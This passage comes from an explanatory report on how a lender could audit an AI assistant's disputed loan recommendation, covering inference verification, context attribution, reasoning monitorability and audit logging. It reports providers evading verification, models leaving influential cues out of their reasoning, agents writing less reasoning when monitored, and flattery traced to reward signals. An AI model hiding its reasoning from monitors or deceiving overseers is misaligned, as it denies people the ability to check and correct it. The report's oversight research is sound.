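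Suppose the trusted copy gives "refer" a score of 2.0 and "proceed" a score of 0.6, or probabilities of about 0.8 and 0.2. If the random numbers are 0.3 and 2.5, adding them to the scores at temperature 1 gives totals of 2.3 and 3.1, so "proceed" is the expected answer even though "refer" was more likely. If the random numbers are 0.3 and 1.5, the totals are 2.3 and 2.1, so "refer" is the expected answer, and a provider that returned "proceed" gets a gap of 0.2.

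One such gap proves little, because rounding can also change the choice between two tokens with close scores. The verifier therefore caps extreme gaps, averages them over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold. To set the threshold, the verifier measures the gaps in runs known to be correct, including runs on any other acceptable hardware. The verifier always continues from the text the provider returned, so a single different token doesn't ruin the rest of the comparison as it would in a replay.

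In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Token-DiFR distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, in which the server stored cached intermediate results at 8-bit precision.

Small faults were harder to find when the verifier accepted several types of hardware, because the threshold had to allow for more variation. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the basic method could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. It also missed a bug that chose at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. With the same hardware and software on both sides, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the smallest faults tested.

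If the lender's recommendations are about 20 tokens long, 300 tokens cover 15 applications, so the method is better suited to checking a day's recommendations than the one the applicant is complaining about. It could help a provider test its own servers for faults such as Anthropic's compiler bug, which removed likely tokens, but Karvonen and colleagues tested it only on simulated bugs.

Their other method, Activation-DiFR, needs far fewer tokens. The provider compresses some of the model's internal numbers into a short fingerprint and sends it with the answer, and the verifier compares it with a fingerprint calculated from the trusted copy. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights. But the fingerprint doesn't show how the provider chose the text, so a dishonest provider could write an answer by hand, run it through the correct model and get a perfect fingerprint.

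Both methods require the model's weights, so the lender could use them on an open-weight model but not on the closed one it rents. Token-DiFR also requires the seed and the provider's method of drawing tokens, except at temperature 0. There, the verifier only has to check that each token had the highest score. A customer can spot-check an open-weight service that way, but a dishonest provider could evade the check by running the proper model only for requests at temperature 0.

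### Proof by cryptography

A zero-knowledge proof could let a customer check that a particular model processed a request without seeing the model's weights. The provider would commit to that model and supply the mathematical proof. This would show that the committed model actually carried out the computation, whereas an exact replay shows only that a configuration can produce the answer.

This takes too long to be practical for language models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds to prove one token from Llama 2 7B, a small model by current standards. A 20-token recommendation would take almost 15 hours, and the lender has 4,000 applications a day. They also cite an estimate from the paper on TOPLOC, an earlier fingerprinting method, that a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would need about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving on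 another system. An exact replay takes about as much computation as generating the answer again, plus the overhead of running a deterministic server in the first place. Token-DiFR takes less computation than that because a model can process a finished text faster than it can generate one.

A proof would also not show whether the configuration was correct. It could show that the right model processed the lender's prompt, but not that the prompt contained the right limit.

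### After a closed model is retired

Customers of a closed model eventually can't rerun it, because the provider retires it. OpenAI has given six months' notice for some models, which may be enough time to move a product to a new model, but people can complain about a decision made with the old one much later than that.

The best time to rerun a disputed case is during the notice period before the model shuts down. Suppose the lender's provider announces in June that the model will shut down in December. The lender can send the disputed March application through the March configuration 100 times and save the results. If it gets "refer" 80 times and "proceed" 20 times, the model's true probability of returning "refer" is probably between 72% and 88%. These runs don't recreate the original response, but they show that the configuration returns "proceed" about one time in five, so that answer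 alone is not evidence of tampering. If "proceed" never appeared, the team would have good reason to look for a difference between the reconstructed configuration and the one that was live in March.

The lender could do the same for a sample of applications nobody has complained about yet. Running 500 applications 100 times each would take 50,000 requests, about as many as the lender normally sends in twelve and a half working days. It would need the original inputs, including the policy passages and memory notes the assistant read at the time.

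Once the model is retired, the lender has to rely on what it stored. The provider might still have the weights, but it would have to agree to run them, and reproducing the output exactly would also require the old serving software and suitable hardware. Sending the application to the successor model would show how that model treats it, but would not be evidence of what the retired model did.

If the lender expects to need exact replays years later, it can run an open-weight model on its own servers in a tested deterministic mode. It could then keep the weights and software for as long as it likes, but it would also have to keep GPUs of the same type working.

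## Can anyone establish why the model gave that answer?

Suppose the lender has kept every part of the March configuration and can still run it. The team knows that the assistant recommended "proceed" and that this configuration does so about one time in five. The team still has to find out what in the application, the instructions or the model led to that recommendation.

### Removing one part of the input

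The assistant's input in March included a note from memory that staff had verified the applicant's income. Nobody had. To measure how much the note mattered, the team can send the application again without it and compare the probability of the recorded answer. If *R* is the recorded answer, *C* the full input and *s*ᵢ the part that the team removes, the effect of that part is

Δᵢ = log *p*(*R* | *C*) − log *p*(*R* | *C* without *s*ᵢ).

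For an answer of several tokens, *p*(*R* | *C*) is the product of the tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. Researchers call this leave-one-out attribution. Here are some invented results for the March application:

| Part removed | Probability of "proceed" | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | |
| Memory note about verified income | 0.05 | 1.39 |
| Request to keep reasons short | 0.19 | 0.05 |
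| Instruction to refer incomes that staff cannot easily verify | 0.60 | −1.10 |

The instruction about unverified incomes has a negative score because it made "proceed" less likely. In 100 runs, the assistant would recommend "proceed" about 20 times with the note and five times without it, so the note made that answer four times as likely and accounts for roughly 15 of the 20. The team can't tell whether the March answer was one of those 15 or would have appeared without the note.

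If the provider reports token probabilities, each test of a one-word answer takes a single request. Otherwise, the team must estimate the probabilities from repeated runs. It needs about 70 runs of each version to distinguish a probability of 0.20 from one of 0.05, and about 25,000 to distinguish 0.20 from 0.19, by the formula used for comparing complaint rates. The team also needs repeated runs if the model writes out its reasoning first, because the note can change the reasoning as well as the final word.

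Removing text can have side effects. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) warns that removing the question disrupts the whole answer, so the question can receive most of the attribution even when the useful evidence is in a retrieved document. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful attribution: the scores must predict what happens when the input changes, and the changes must be of a kind that appeared in the model's training. An application with its income field blanked out may fail the second condition. Replacing a part is often a cleaner test than removing it. To test the mistyped limit, the team would change 53% to 35% and leave everything else unchanged.

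### Two instructions with the same effect

Leave-one-out can miss two parts of the input that have the same effect, as can line-by-line ablation of a system prompt. Suppose a retrieved document also states that staff have verified the income. "Proceed" has a probability of 0.20 with both statements, 0.19 with either one alone and 0.02 with neither. Removing one statement at a time gives each a score of log(0.20 / 0.19), or 0.05, so the team would conclude that neither mattered. Removing both gives a score of log(0.20 / 0.02), or 2.30.

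Shapley values, a method from game theory, solve this by adding the parts one by one in different orders and averaging the change each part makes. Whichever statement comes first raises the log-probability by log(0.19 / 0.02), or 2.25, and the second raises it by 0.05. Each statement comes first in half the orders, so each scores 1.15, and the two scores add up to the full effect of 2.30.

With 20 parts there are more than a million possible combinations, so researchers test a sample of random orders, as *TracLLM* (2025) describes. Each order still takes about 20 requests. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) concludes that leave-one-out is a reasonable choice on a small budget but less accurate and less robust. Its error can be large. In a three-agent example from *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the reference scores were 3, 11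 and 0, but leave-one-out gave 0, 8 and 0, missing the first agent's contribution entirely.

### Attribution with fewer requests

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "context attribution" for finding which parts of a model's input led it to make a particular statement. They distinguish this from finding text that supports the statement. A lending policy might support "proceed" for anyone with a verified income, but the assistant recommended it because of the false memory note. The citations that many assistants attach to their answers usually identify supporting text.

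ContextCite creates random versions of the input, each with about half of the sentences missing, and calculates how likely the original answer is under each version. It fits a simple linear model that predicts this likelihood based on which sentences were present. The fitting method pushes most sentences' weights to zero, and the remaining weights are the attribution scores. In one example, 32 versions were enough for an input of 98 sentences, while removing one sentence at a time would have needed 98. Both sentences in any given pair are missing from about a quarter of the versions, so the method can also detect duplicates that removing one sentence at a time would miss.

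With only 32 versions per answer, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives on three benchmarks and two small open-weight models. One alternative added up the model's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token. That worked almost as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini, so it is not a dependable shortcut. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also planted malicious instructions in the input. When an attack succeeded, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. Successful attacks are easy to trace because one passage has a large effect. An applicant's line of white type would probably be easy to trace for the same reason, but a mildly misleading policy passage might not be.

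The lender's main obstacle is access to the model's output scores. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) points out that ContextCite needs the full scores, which many commercial services do not provide.

Later work has mostly tried to make attribution cheaper. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out scores by reusing cached computations, testing large blocks of text before smaller ones, and letting a smaller model stand in for the original. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate the effect of removing every token at once, using a number of model evaluations that does not grow with the length of the input. For a maximum error of *ε*, the number grows in proportion to

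√log(1/*ε*) / *ε*,

so halving the error slightly more than doubles the work. They also prove that no method with the same kind of access can do substantially better.

The method gradually reduces the influence of tokens instead of deleting them, and measures how the output changes. Its guarantee holds only if the output changes smoothly enough, a property the paper calls stability. Experiments were consistent with stability, but the model tested was very small, with one billion parameters. The method also needs access to the model's internal calculations. It is faster than computing leave-one-out scores directly, but because it estimates those same scores, it would also miss the lender's duplicated statement.

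A passage can also get a low score because the model already knows the fact it states, so removing the passage may change nothing. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) trained models on certain documents and then supplied passages from the same documents as context. The four attribution methods they tested ranked passages quite differently before and after this training. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was between 0.36 and 0.43, where 1 means the same ranking.

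Trinh and colleagues treat this as a failure because a system might discard a document that supports the answer, but it matters less to the lender's team. If the assistant would have recommended "proceed" without a policy passage, a score near zero is accurate because the passage did not change the outcome. The team would be wrong only if it concluded that the passage was irrelevant to the decision.

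### Asking the model

The easiest test is to ask the model why it gave that answer. The June model has no memory of the March run, so its explanation can only be a guess based on the same text the team is reading. Researchers have measured how accurate such guesses are by comparing them with the results of removal tests.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave 11 leading models questions that included a user's suggested answer, and told the models to end by naming any information they had relied on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. When a model had followed the suggestion, they counted it as influential if the model gave the same answer at most once in the four repeats, and as having no influence if the model gave that answer at least three times.

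When a suggestion had influenced the answer, nine of the 11 models acknowledged it in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71% and GPT-5.5 in 55%, but when a suggestion had made no difference, they still credited it in 65% and 23% of cases. Averaging each model's accuracy on the two kinds of suggestion gives scores between 0.50 and 0.66, where random guessing would score 0.50. An answer of "none" from the lender's model would therefore be very weak evidence that the memory note had no effect.

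Zhou and colleagues improved this by training four open-weight models on the results of their own removal tests, which raised the average to between 0.85 and 0.90. One of these models still made a mistake in about one in six responses. The training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool results and other models' answers, and the improvement carried over partly to question metadata and claims of expertise. They also tested notes in the system prompt, where the lender's mistyped limit was, but do not list them among the types that improved. Training only on user suggestions made attribution worse for other kinds of information.

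*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested whether models can predict how a change to a prompt would affect their answers. The researchers added a short misleading statement to a maths problem whose answer was 623. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten. When asked separately whether the edit would change their answer, both models predicted that it would not.

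Claude Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake when predicting what code it would write. Zeng and colleagues asked it whether a request for helper variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_" would change whether its code used an explicit loop. The model predicted no change, but its code contained a loop in all five samples with the request and in two of five without it.

Their benchmark also tests whether models can identify which part of a prompt affects the output most, which is what the lender's team wants to know. Across the benchmark, current models did somewhat better than a rule that always predicts the most common result. Further training improved their performance, but apparently not by giving them special access to their own workings. The team can use a model's explanation to decide what to test first, then rely on the test results as evidence.

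### Reading the reasoning

Reasoning that the model wrote before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought, is better evidence because it was part of the model's input when it produced the recommendation. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of question that someone might use this text to answer. Two matter to the lender: what steps the model took, and what influenced its answer. If the assistant wrote that the applicant earned £42,000 a month when the form gave £42,000 a year, the team has found the faulty step. But the memory note may have influenced the result even if the text never mentions it.

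Zhou and colleagues cite experiments going back to 2023 in which models left influential cues out of their reasoning. They also cite Young's finding that reasoning models acknowledge misleading hints more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. Zhou and colleagues saw the same gap when they used another team's method to train a model to acknowledge such influences in its reasoning. The model scored 0.74 for doing so in its reasoning but 0.50, the level of chance, in its final answer. The one-line reason that the lender's loan officers see is therefore likely to leave out more than the full reasoning does.

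The lender may not be able to get the full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gave API customers summaries of the reasoning in May 2026 and withheld the original text. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models returned no reasoning by default, and a model wrote Anthropic's summaries. A summary may omit the one sentence that mentions the note.

Even a model's complete reasoning is becoming less informative. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors detected misbehaviour better when they read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning usually made detection easier. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying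 paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

One of these properties is that models need to write things down to solve hard problems. But without writing any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026). The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. Comparing a repayment with 35% of someone's income takes a person a few seconds, so a current model could decide most of the lender's cases without writing down anything useful.

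AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. It gives no figure for how often models leave content out without being told to. 凤凰网 mentions an OpenAI test in which agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) tracked two abilities that they call imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling what the reasoning contains. Models that predict ordinary text more accurately after their initial training are better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some changes to a model's architecture help too. Reinforcement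 learning and training on model-written text can increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers expect monitoring to get harder as models become more capable. If they are right, the written reasoning will become a poorer record each time the lender moves to a newer model.

### Tracing features inside the model

Someone who has the model's weights can examine the calculation itself. A language model alternates between attention, which moves information between tokens, and blocks called MLPs, which process each token's information separately. The numbers inside an MLP are hard to interpret individually, so researchers train a substitute, called a transcoder, to produce the same output from the same input using a small number of active features. Some features correspond to things people recognise, such as a place or a grammatical form.

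*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a version called a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can contribute to its own layer and every later one. If **z**ₗ holds the active features at layer *l*, and the matrix **W**ₗ→ₘ determines what they contribute to layer *m*, the substitute for that layer's MLP output is

**ŷ**ₘ = Σₗ≤ₘ **W**ₗ→ₘ **z**ₗ.

Replacing every MLP in this way produces a replacement model. On a large collection of ordinary text, its most likely next token matched the original model's for only about 50% of prompts. To study a particular prompt, researchers therefore make a local version. They run the original model, copy its attention patterns and certain scaling factors, and add a correction at each layer for whatever the features failed to reproduce. The local version behaves exactly like the original, but only on that input, as *Latent Planning Emerges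 with Scale* (2026) explains. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it does not show that the features capture the original model's calculation.

With the attention patterns fixed, each feature has a linear effect on later ones. Researchers calculate these effects and draw them as an attribution graph that runs from the input tokens through the features to the output token. They remove the weak connections and interpret the rest by hand. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the technique to a model that also processes images, but still relies on human experts to work out the final circuit.

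For the March application, a graph might connect the words "income verified" in the memory note to a feature for reliable income, and then to "proceed". It would not show why the model attended to the note instead of the missing payslips, because the method copies the attention patterns without explaining them. To confirm the connection, researchers would have to suppress the feature in the original model and check whether "refer" became more likely.

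Many prompts do not produce a readable graph. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who introduced the technique in 2025, reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) improved the substitutes by letting the number of active features vary between layers while keeping the total the same. On 100 prompts, this raised the share of influence that travels from input to output entirely through features (the replacement score) from 0.577 to 0.617. The remaining 38% still passed through correction terms that nobody can interpret. This modest improvement does not make the graphs dependable enough to settle a complaint about one loan.

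### Tracing an answer to training data

If neither the instructions nor the retrieved text explains an answer, the cause may be something the model learned in training. Ideally, a researcher would test a training document the way the lender's team tested the memory note, by removing it and measuring the change in the probability of the recorded answer. That would mean retraining the model for each document, which nobody can afford, so researchers estimate the result. Influence functions, for example, use gradients to approximate how removing a document would have changed the model's weights.

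Liaw and colleagues describe a method by Gunn that predicts, with guaranteed accuracy, the effect of removing many different sets of training examples. But the number of training runs it needs grows with 1/*ε*², where *ε* is the error, so reducing the error tenfold takes about 100 times as many runs. They also cite accuracy guarantees for influence functions, but these apply to convex problems, which are mathematically much simpler than training a language model.

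Matching text takes much less computation. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data of the institute's own open models for passages that match an output word for word. A long and unusual match is good evidence that the model was trained on the text. A common phrase such as "income appears stable" may have thousands of matches, none of which would establish what caused the recommendation. The search would also miss any source that the model paraphrased.

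Both approaches require the training data, so the lender can't use them on its rented model. They also wouldn't help with most configuration faults, because errors like the mistyped limit were never in the training data. They could help a provider whose model has learned something false, but they are less suited to a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI traced to the signals it used to reward answers, not to particular documents.

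### Finding the step that went wrong

The recommendation may be the last of several steps. Suppose one run of the model writes a query to the credit bureau, another summarises the uploaded documents, and a third reads both results and recommends "proceed". If the summary wrongly described a joint account as the applicant's alone, the third run may have worked correctly from false information.

Researchers call the search for such a step failure attribution. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a decisive error as a step whose correction would have made the run succeed. If several steps qualify, the convention is to blame the earliest, which often comes before the step where somebody notices the problem. When the agents' choices are random, a correction may work only some of the time, so testing it properly would again take repeated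 runs.

Investigators usually give the log to a language model and ask it to find the mistake. *DeFA* (2026) reports results on Who&When, a common benchmark for this task. A basic method that checks the log one step at a time found the exact step in 22% to 27% of cases, depending on the model used. It got within three steps in about 60% of cases and named the right agent in 41% to 47%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that naming the agent is easier, since one agent may act many times. Getting within three steps would help the lender if the log had 100 steps, but not if it had five.

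*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) gives several reasons for the low scores. Logs can run to hundreds of steps, language models are unreliable judges of long ones, and human experts may disagree about which step was decisive. Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark, avoids that disagreement by using deliberately created failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's developers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the 12,326 cases in which the run then failed, so the decisive step is known. But real failures often involve several smaller mistakes, as the Grok and Claude Code incidents did, so a method that scores well on Who&When Pro might not do as well on them.

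### What the lender can use

Most of the methods that look deepest into a model need weights or data that only the provider has:

| Method | What it can show about the March answer | What it requires | Can the lender use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing or changing input | How much one part changed the chance of "proceed" | The complete recorded input and a working copy of the configuration | Yes, until the provider retires the model |
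| ContextCite and similar methods | The same, for many parts at once | Also the probability of a given answer | Only if the provider reports it |
| Asking the model | Ideas about what to test | One request | Yes, but not as proof |
| Written reasoning | Steps the model wrote down at the time | The original text | Often only as a summary |
| Attribution graphs | Which internal features may have led to a word | Weights, a trained transcoder and expert time | No |
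| Training-data attribution | Documents that may have influenced the model | Training data and usually weights | No |
| Failure attribution | The step that probably went wrong | A complete log of every step | Yes, if its software kept one |

The lender can establish more if the fault was in the configuration shared across all applications, because it doesn't have to explain any single answer. It can take 200 applications with repayments between 35% and 53% of income and run each twice, once with the mistyped limit of 53% in the prompt and once with the correct limit of 35%. Suppose the model answers "proceed" 150 times with the 53% limit and 20 times with the 35% limit, a gap of 130. If the limit made no difference, random sampling would typically produce a gap of about 10.

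The lender can also check which applicants the difference affects. If the number is the cause, recommendations should change for applicants between the two limits and stay about the same for everyone else. That pattern isn't visible in a single application, just as the repeated $34 million valuations in the Veterans Affairs review weren't visible in any single contract. Even after the provider has retired the model, the lender could look for the pattern by comparing the recommendations it recorded before, during and after the three days when the wrong limit was live.

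The comparison would establish that the typing mistake changed some recommendations, but not that it changed any particular one. Some of the 150 applications that got "proceed" under the wrong limit would also have got it under the right one. If the March applicant's repayments came to 30% of income, the application was below both limits, so the mistake probably doesn't explain that "proceed". The team should then go back to the memory note.

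## What must be recorded for each answer?

The lender's team needs the memory note as it stood in March, along with the policy text and the credit bureau's reply from that day. All of these may have changed by June, so the lender's software has to save them when the assistant answers.

### One record, written out

Anything that can differ between two requests has to be in the record itself or in a stored file that the record identifies. A hash can identify the file. This is a short code that a program calculates from the file's contents, and in practice even a one-character change gives a different code. Here is a possible record of the disputed March answer, with shortened hashes:

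| Field | Recorded value | What the team can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 17 March 2026, 10:42:07.318 UTC | Which changes came before the answer |
| Request identifiers | Lender's A-20871; provider's 7Kx2… | Which entries in other systems belong to this answer |
| Model | Exact version requested, and version named in the response | Whether the provider substituted another model |
| Configuration | Hash 5b0e… | Which system prompt, tool descriptions and filter rules were live |
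| Assembled input | Full text as sent, hash 91d4… | What the model actually received |
| Retrieved passages | Lending policy, version 14, sections 3.2 and 5.1 | Whether the policy text was correct that day |
| Memory notes | "Staff have verified income", saved after the January application | Where a false statement came from |
| Tool calls and results | Credit bureau query and complete reply | Whether outside data was wrong |
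| Decoding settings | Temperature 1, top-p 1, no seed | How to replay the request |
| Raw output | "Proceed", "income appears stable", and the provider's summary of the reasoning | What the model produced |
| Filtered output | Same as raw | What the loan officer saw |
| Human action | Loan officer accepted at 10:44; no underwriter | Whether anyone checked the recommendation |

The team can use the memory entry to find the January record and check whether the note began as the model's own statement that "income appears stable".

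When the software leaves a setting out of a request, the record should note the omission, because the provider's default applied and the provider may later change it. Times need a time zone, since the hour from 1 to 2 a.m. happens twice when British clocks go back in October. If one application involves several runs of the model, each run needs its own record, linked to the others by the application number.

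The human action is easy to leave out of the record because it happens after the model has finished. A note of what each reviewer saw and decided would have helped ProPublica find out whether the "munchable" labels led to cancelled contracts.

At about 20 kB each, 4,000 records take up 80 MB a day, or about 29 GB a year if the lender operates every day. Suppose the system prompt, tool descriptions and filter rules come to another 40 kB. Copying them into every record would add about 58 GB a year. If the lender instead stores each version once and cites its hash in each record, 50 versions a year take up 2 MB. Uploaded bank statements are larger, but the lender keeps those anyway, so the record can cite them by hash as well.

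### The template and the text that was sent

The lender should record the assembled text at the last point before that text leaves its own systems. Staff edit only the prompt template, but logging just the template's version would not have revealed xAI's July 2025 fault, in which upstream code changed Grok's input without changing the prompt file.

With that text, the lender can also run an automatic check. A separate program can rebuild the input from the approved template, the retrieved passages, the memory notes and the application, and compare its hash with the hash of the text that was sent. If they differ, some code has added, removed or rearranged text that the record doesn't account for. The lender could detect this on the first affected request. The checking program must not share the code that assembles the real input, though, or it will make the same mistake and the hashes will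 match. Even a separate program would accept the mistyped 53% limit, because that error was in the template itself.

The provider may add its own text after the request arrives, as xAI does for customers of its API. The lender can't see that text, but providers usually report how many input tokens they processed, because they charge by the token. If the count for a fixed test request rises by 300 overnight and the lender has changed nothing, the provider may have added instructions or changed how it splits text into tokens.

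### The record of changes

The configuration hash identifies the prompt behind the March answer, but the lender needs a second kind of record to trace how that prompt went live. This record should have one entry for each change. Each entry should contain the old and new text, who made the change and why, the tests, who approved it, the share of traffic it applied to, and when it went live and ended.

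Suppose an employee saved version 31 of the system prompt before work on Monday 9 March, with the stated reason "shorten the affordability rule". A colleague approved it. The test set contained no applications with repayments between 35% and 53% of income, and the new version went to all traffic at once. Version 32 restored the 35% limit before opening on Thursday 12 March. Hash 5b0e… belongs to version 32, so the team can now rule out the typing mistake as the direct cause of the answer on 17 March. The entry also shows that the approver missed a mismatch between the stated reason, which was only to shorten the rule, and the edit, which also changed its number.

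The lender might try a new prompt on 5% of applications while the old one handles the rest. The change record would give the dates of the trial, but only the hash in each answer's record would show which applications were in it.

Changes at the provider, including retirement notices, new defaults and incident reports, belong in the same list. Each entry needs both the date the change happened and the date the lender learned of it. In September 2025, Anthropic's customers read about faults that had begun in August. A list with only the later date would make their August answers look unaffected.

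### An audit trail for answers, changes and approvals

Ojewale and colleagues propose recording technical events and human decisions in one chronological trail. A company that trains a model would log where each part of the training data came from and who approved the training run. A deployer would log its choice of model, how it adapted the model, the tests it relied on and the decision to launch. After launch, the trail would continue with configuration changes, requests and responses, filter activations, signs of drift, and incidents.

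The audit trail architecture has three layers: capture, store and use. In the capture layer, small programs called emitters sit inside existing tools and record events as they happen. People add entries for approvals, waivers of normal controls, and attestations, such as a statement that a licence permits the intended use. Each of these entries records who made the decision, the reason and the scope. The store layer allows new entries to be added but makes changes to existing ones detectable. In the use layer, auditors check the trail's integrity, reconstruct a timeline or export part of the trail as evidence.

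All entries share a short set of fields, including the time, the system, the responsible person and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. An industry could add its own rules, such as requiring an approval before every completed deployment. With that rule, the lender would notice a prompt edit that nobody had reviewed, but version 31 would pass because a colleague had approved it.

Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small open-source Python library that covers part of the design. One emitter plugs into Hugging Face's training software. Another runs in a web service and logs hashes of each request and response, the response time and, optionally, a short preview of the text. A command-line tool records approvals, waivers and attestations.

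The library's entries would not be enough to investigate the March answer. The proposed deployment events record the prompt template's identifier, not the text that the model received. A hash lets the lender confirm that a saved prompt is the right one, but nobody can recover an unsaved prompt from its hash. In the full design, such entries can point to more detailed internal logs with stricter access, where the lender's record would belong.

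The library shows that ordinary tools can produce such a trail. The paper calls the extra work for the system modest but gives no measurements of it, and no auditors tested the trail in a real investigation. Ojewale and colleagues call for studies of how developers, auditors and regulators use these trails, and for field experiments on whether having one changes behaviour. They also caution that a trail shows the order of events, not their causes, and that people will need good search tools. The lender alone could write almost 1.5 million answer records a year.

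### Linking entries with hashes

The library uses a hash chain to make alterations detectable. It computes each entry's hash by applying SHA-256, a standard hash function, to the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. For the first entry, it uses the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash.

A much simpler hash shows how this works. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the number in the new entry, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The starting value is 1, and the three entries are the limits in three successive versions of the lender's prompt. The last column shows the hashes the chain would need if someone changed the 53 to 35 to hide the mistake.

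| Entry | Limit | Hash as first written | Hash needed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 66 | 66 |
| 2 | 53 | 105 | 87 |
| 3 | 35 | 299 | 738 |

If the forger changes only the limit, the second entry still has the hash 105, but its contents now hash to 87. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. Correcting that hash to 87 creates a mismatch in the third entry, whose hash should now be 738.

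With this toy hash, a forger could also find a different number that gives the same result. For example, 1,050 in the second entry also produces 105. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a substitute for it.

However, the calculation involves no secret, so someone with full control of the file can replace 105 and 299 with 87 and 738, and the forged chain will pass every check. The defence is an outside anchor, a copy of the latest hash held by somebody the forger doesn't control, such as an auditor or a timestamping service. If the lender had sent 299 to its auditor, the mismatch with 738 would expose the forgery. With one anchor a day, a forger could rewrite only the entries since the last one undetected. Ojewale and colleagues mention anchors and digital signatures as ways to strengthen a trail, but their library's store relies on the chain alone.

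Replaying a plain chain can't confirm that nobody has cut the trail short, although they write that it does. If someone deletes the third and last entry, the first two still fit together, and again only an outside record of the latest hash or the number of entries would reveal the loss.

A chain also cannot reveal that an entry was false when it was written, or that an event was never recorded. If the employee logs a change of limit as "wording only", the chain will protect that description just as it would a true one. To find missing records, the lender needs an independent count, such as the number of requests on the provider's bill. If the provider bills for 4,000 requests on a day when the trail contains 3,970 records, 30 are missing.

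### Logging standards

Common field names would make it easier to compare records from different companies. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines such names for the data that software collects about its own operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a type of entry for a single call to a model and recommends a name for the entry that combines the operation with the requested model. A lender whose provider reroutes requests would also have to save the name of the model that answered.

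These conventions are still in "Development", the least settled of the project's three stages. Wang (2026), of the software company TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August.

The field names have changed several times. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 reorganised the chat history and replaced the field that identifies the provider. Version 1.40 added an entry type for retrieval, and version 1.41 added reasoning tokens. If the lender searches two years of records using only a field's current name, it may miss older records without getting an error message. The lender should save the version of the conventions with each record.

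A bigger difficulty for investigators is that the prompt and output may be missing. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, says that finding the cause of a bad answer usually means reading both, but under standard conventions, software doesn't record them by default because they are sensitive. A lender that installed logging software and never changed its defaults could have a year of model names, timings and token counts but no copy of the memory note.

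Two formal standards are also in preparation. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is a draft of ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging. National standards bodies could vote on it until February 2026. It describes typical parts of a log entry, such as a timestamp, source, event type, data and severity level. Companies are to choose which events to log based on risk, and to document their criteria, the accuracy of their timestamps and their retention policy.

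They must also specify what happens when logging fails, for instance because the storage is full. The lender could let the assistant continue without records, or send every application to an underwriter until logging works again. The second option is slower but avoids recommendations that nobody can reconstruct.

According to the draft, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. Few people designing the lender's log, for example, would have expected a complaint to depend on a one-line memory note. That is a good reason to record too much at first and cut back later.

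*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage. ISO's August update (ISO, 2026) does not list it among the standards published in July. The European edition is planned for June 2027.

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard from May 2026, builds on the ISO/IEC text and is meant to support the logging rules in the EU's AI Act. It defines traceability under those rules as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that a system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The lender needs more than that, because its assistant could meet both conditions on 17 March and still recommend "proceed" because of a false note.

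VDE, a German technical association, notes that the European draft also distinguishes changes inside the system from changes outside it, such as different users. This distinction is useful when recommendations shift, because the assistant may recommend "refer" more often if more self-employed people apply, even when the configuration has no fault.

### Personal data in the records

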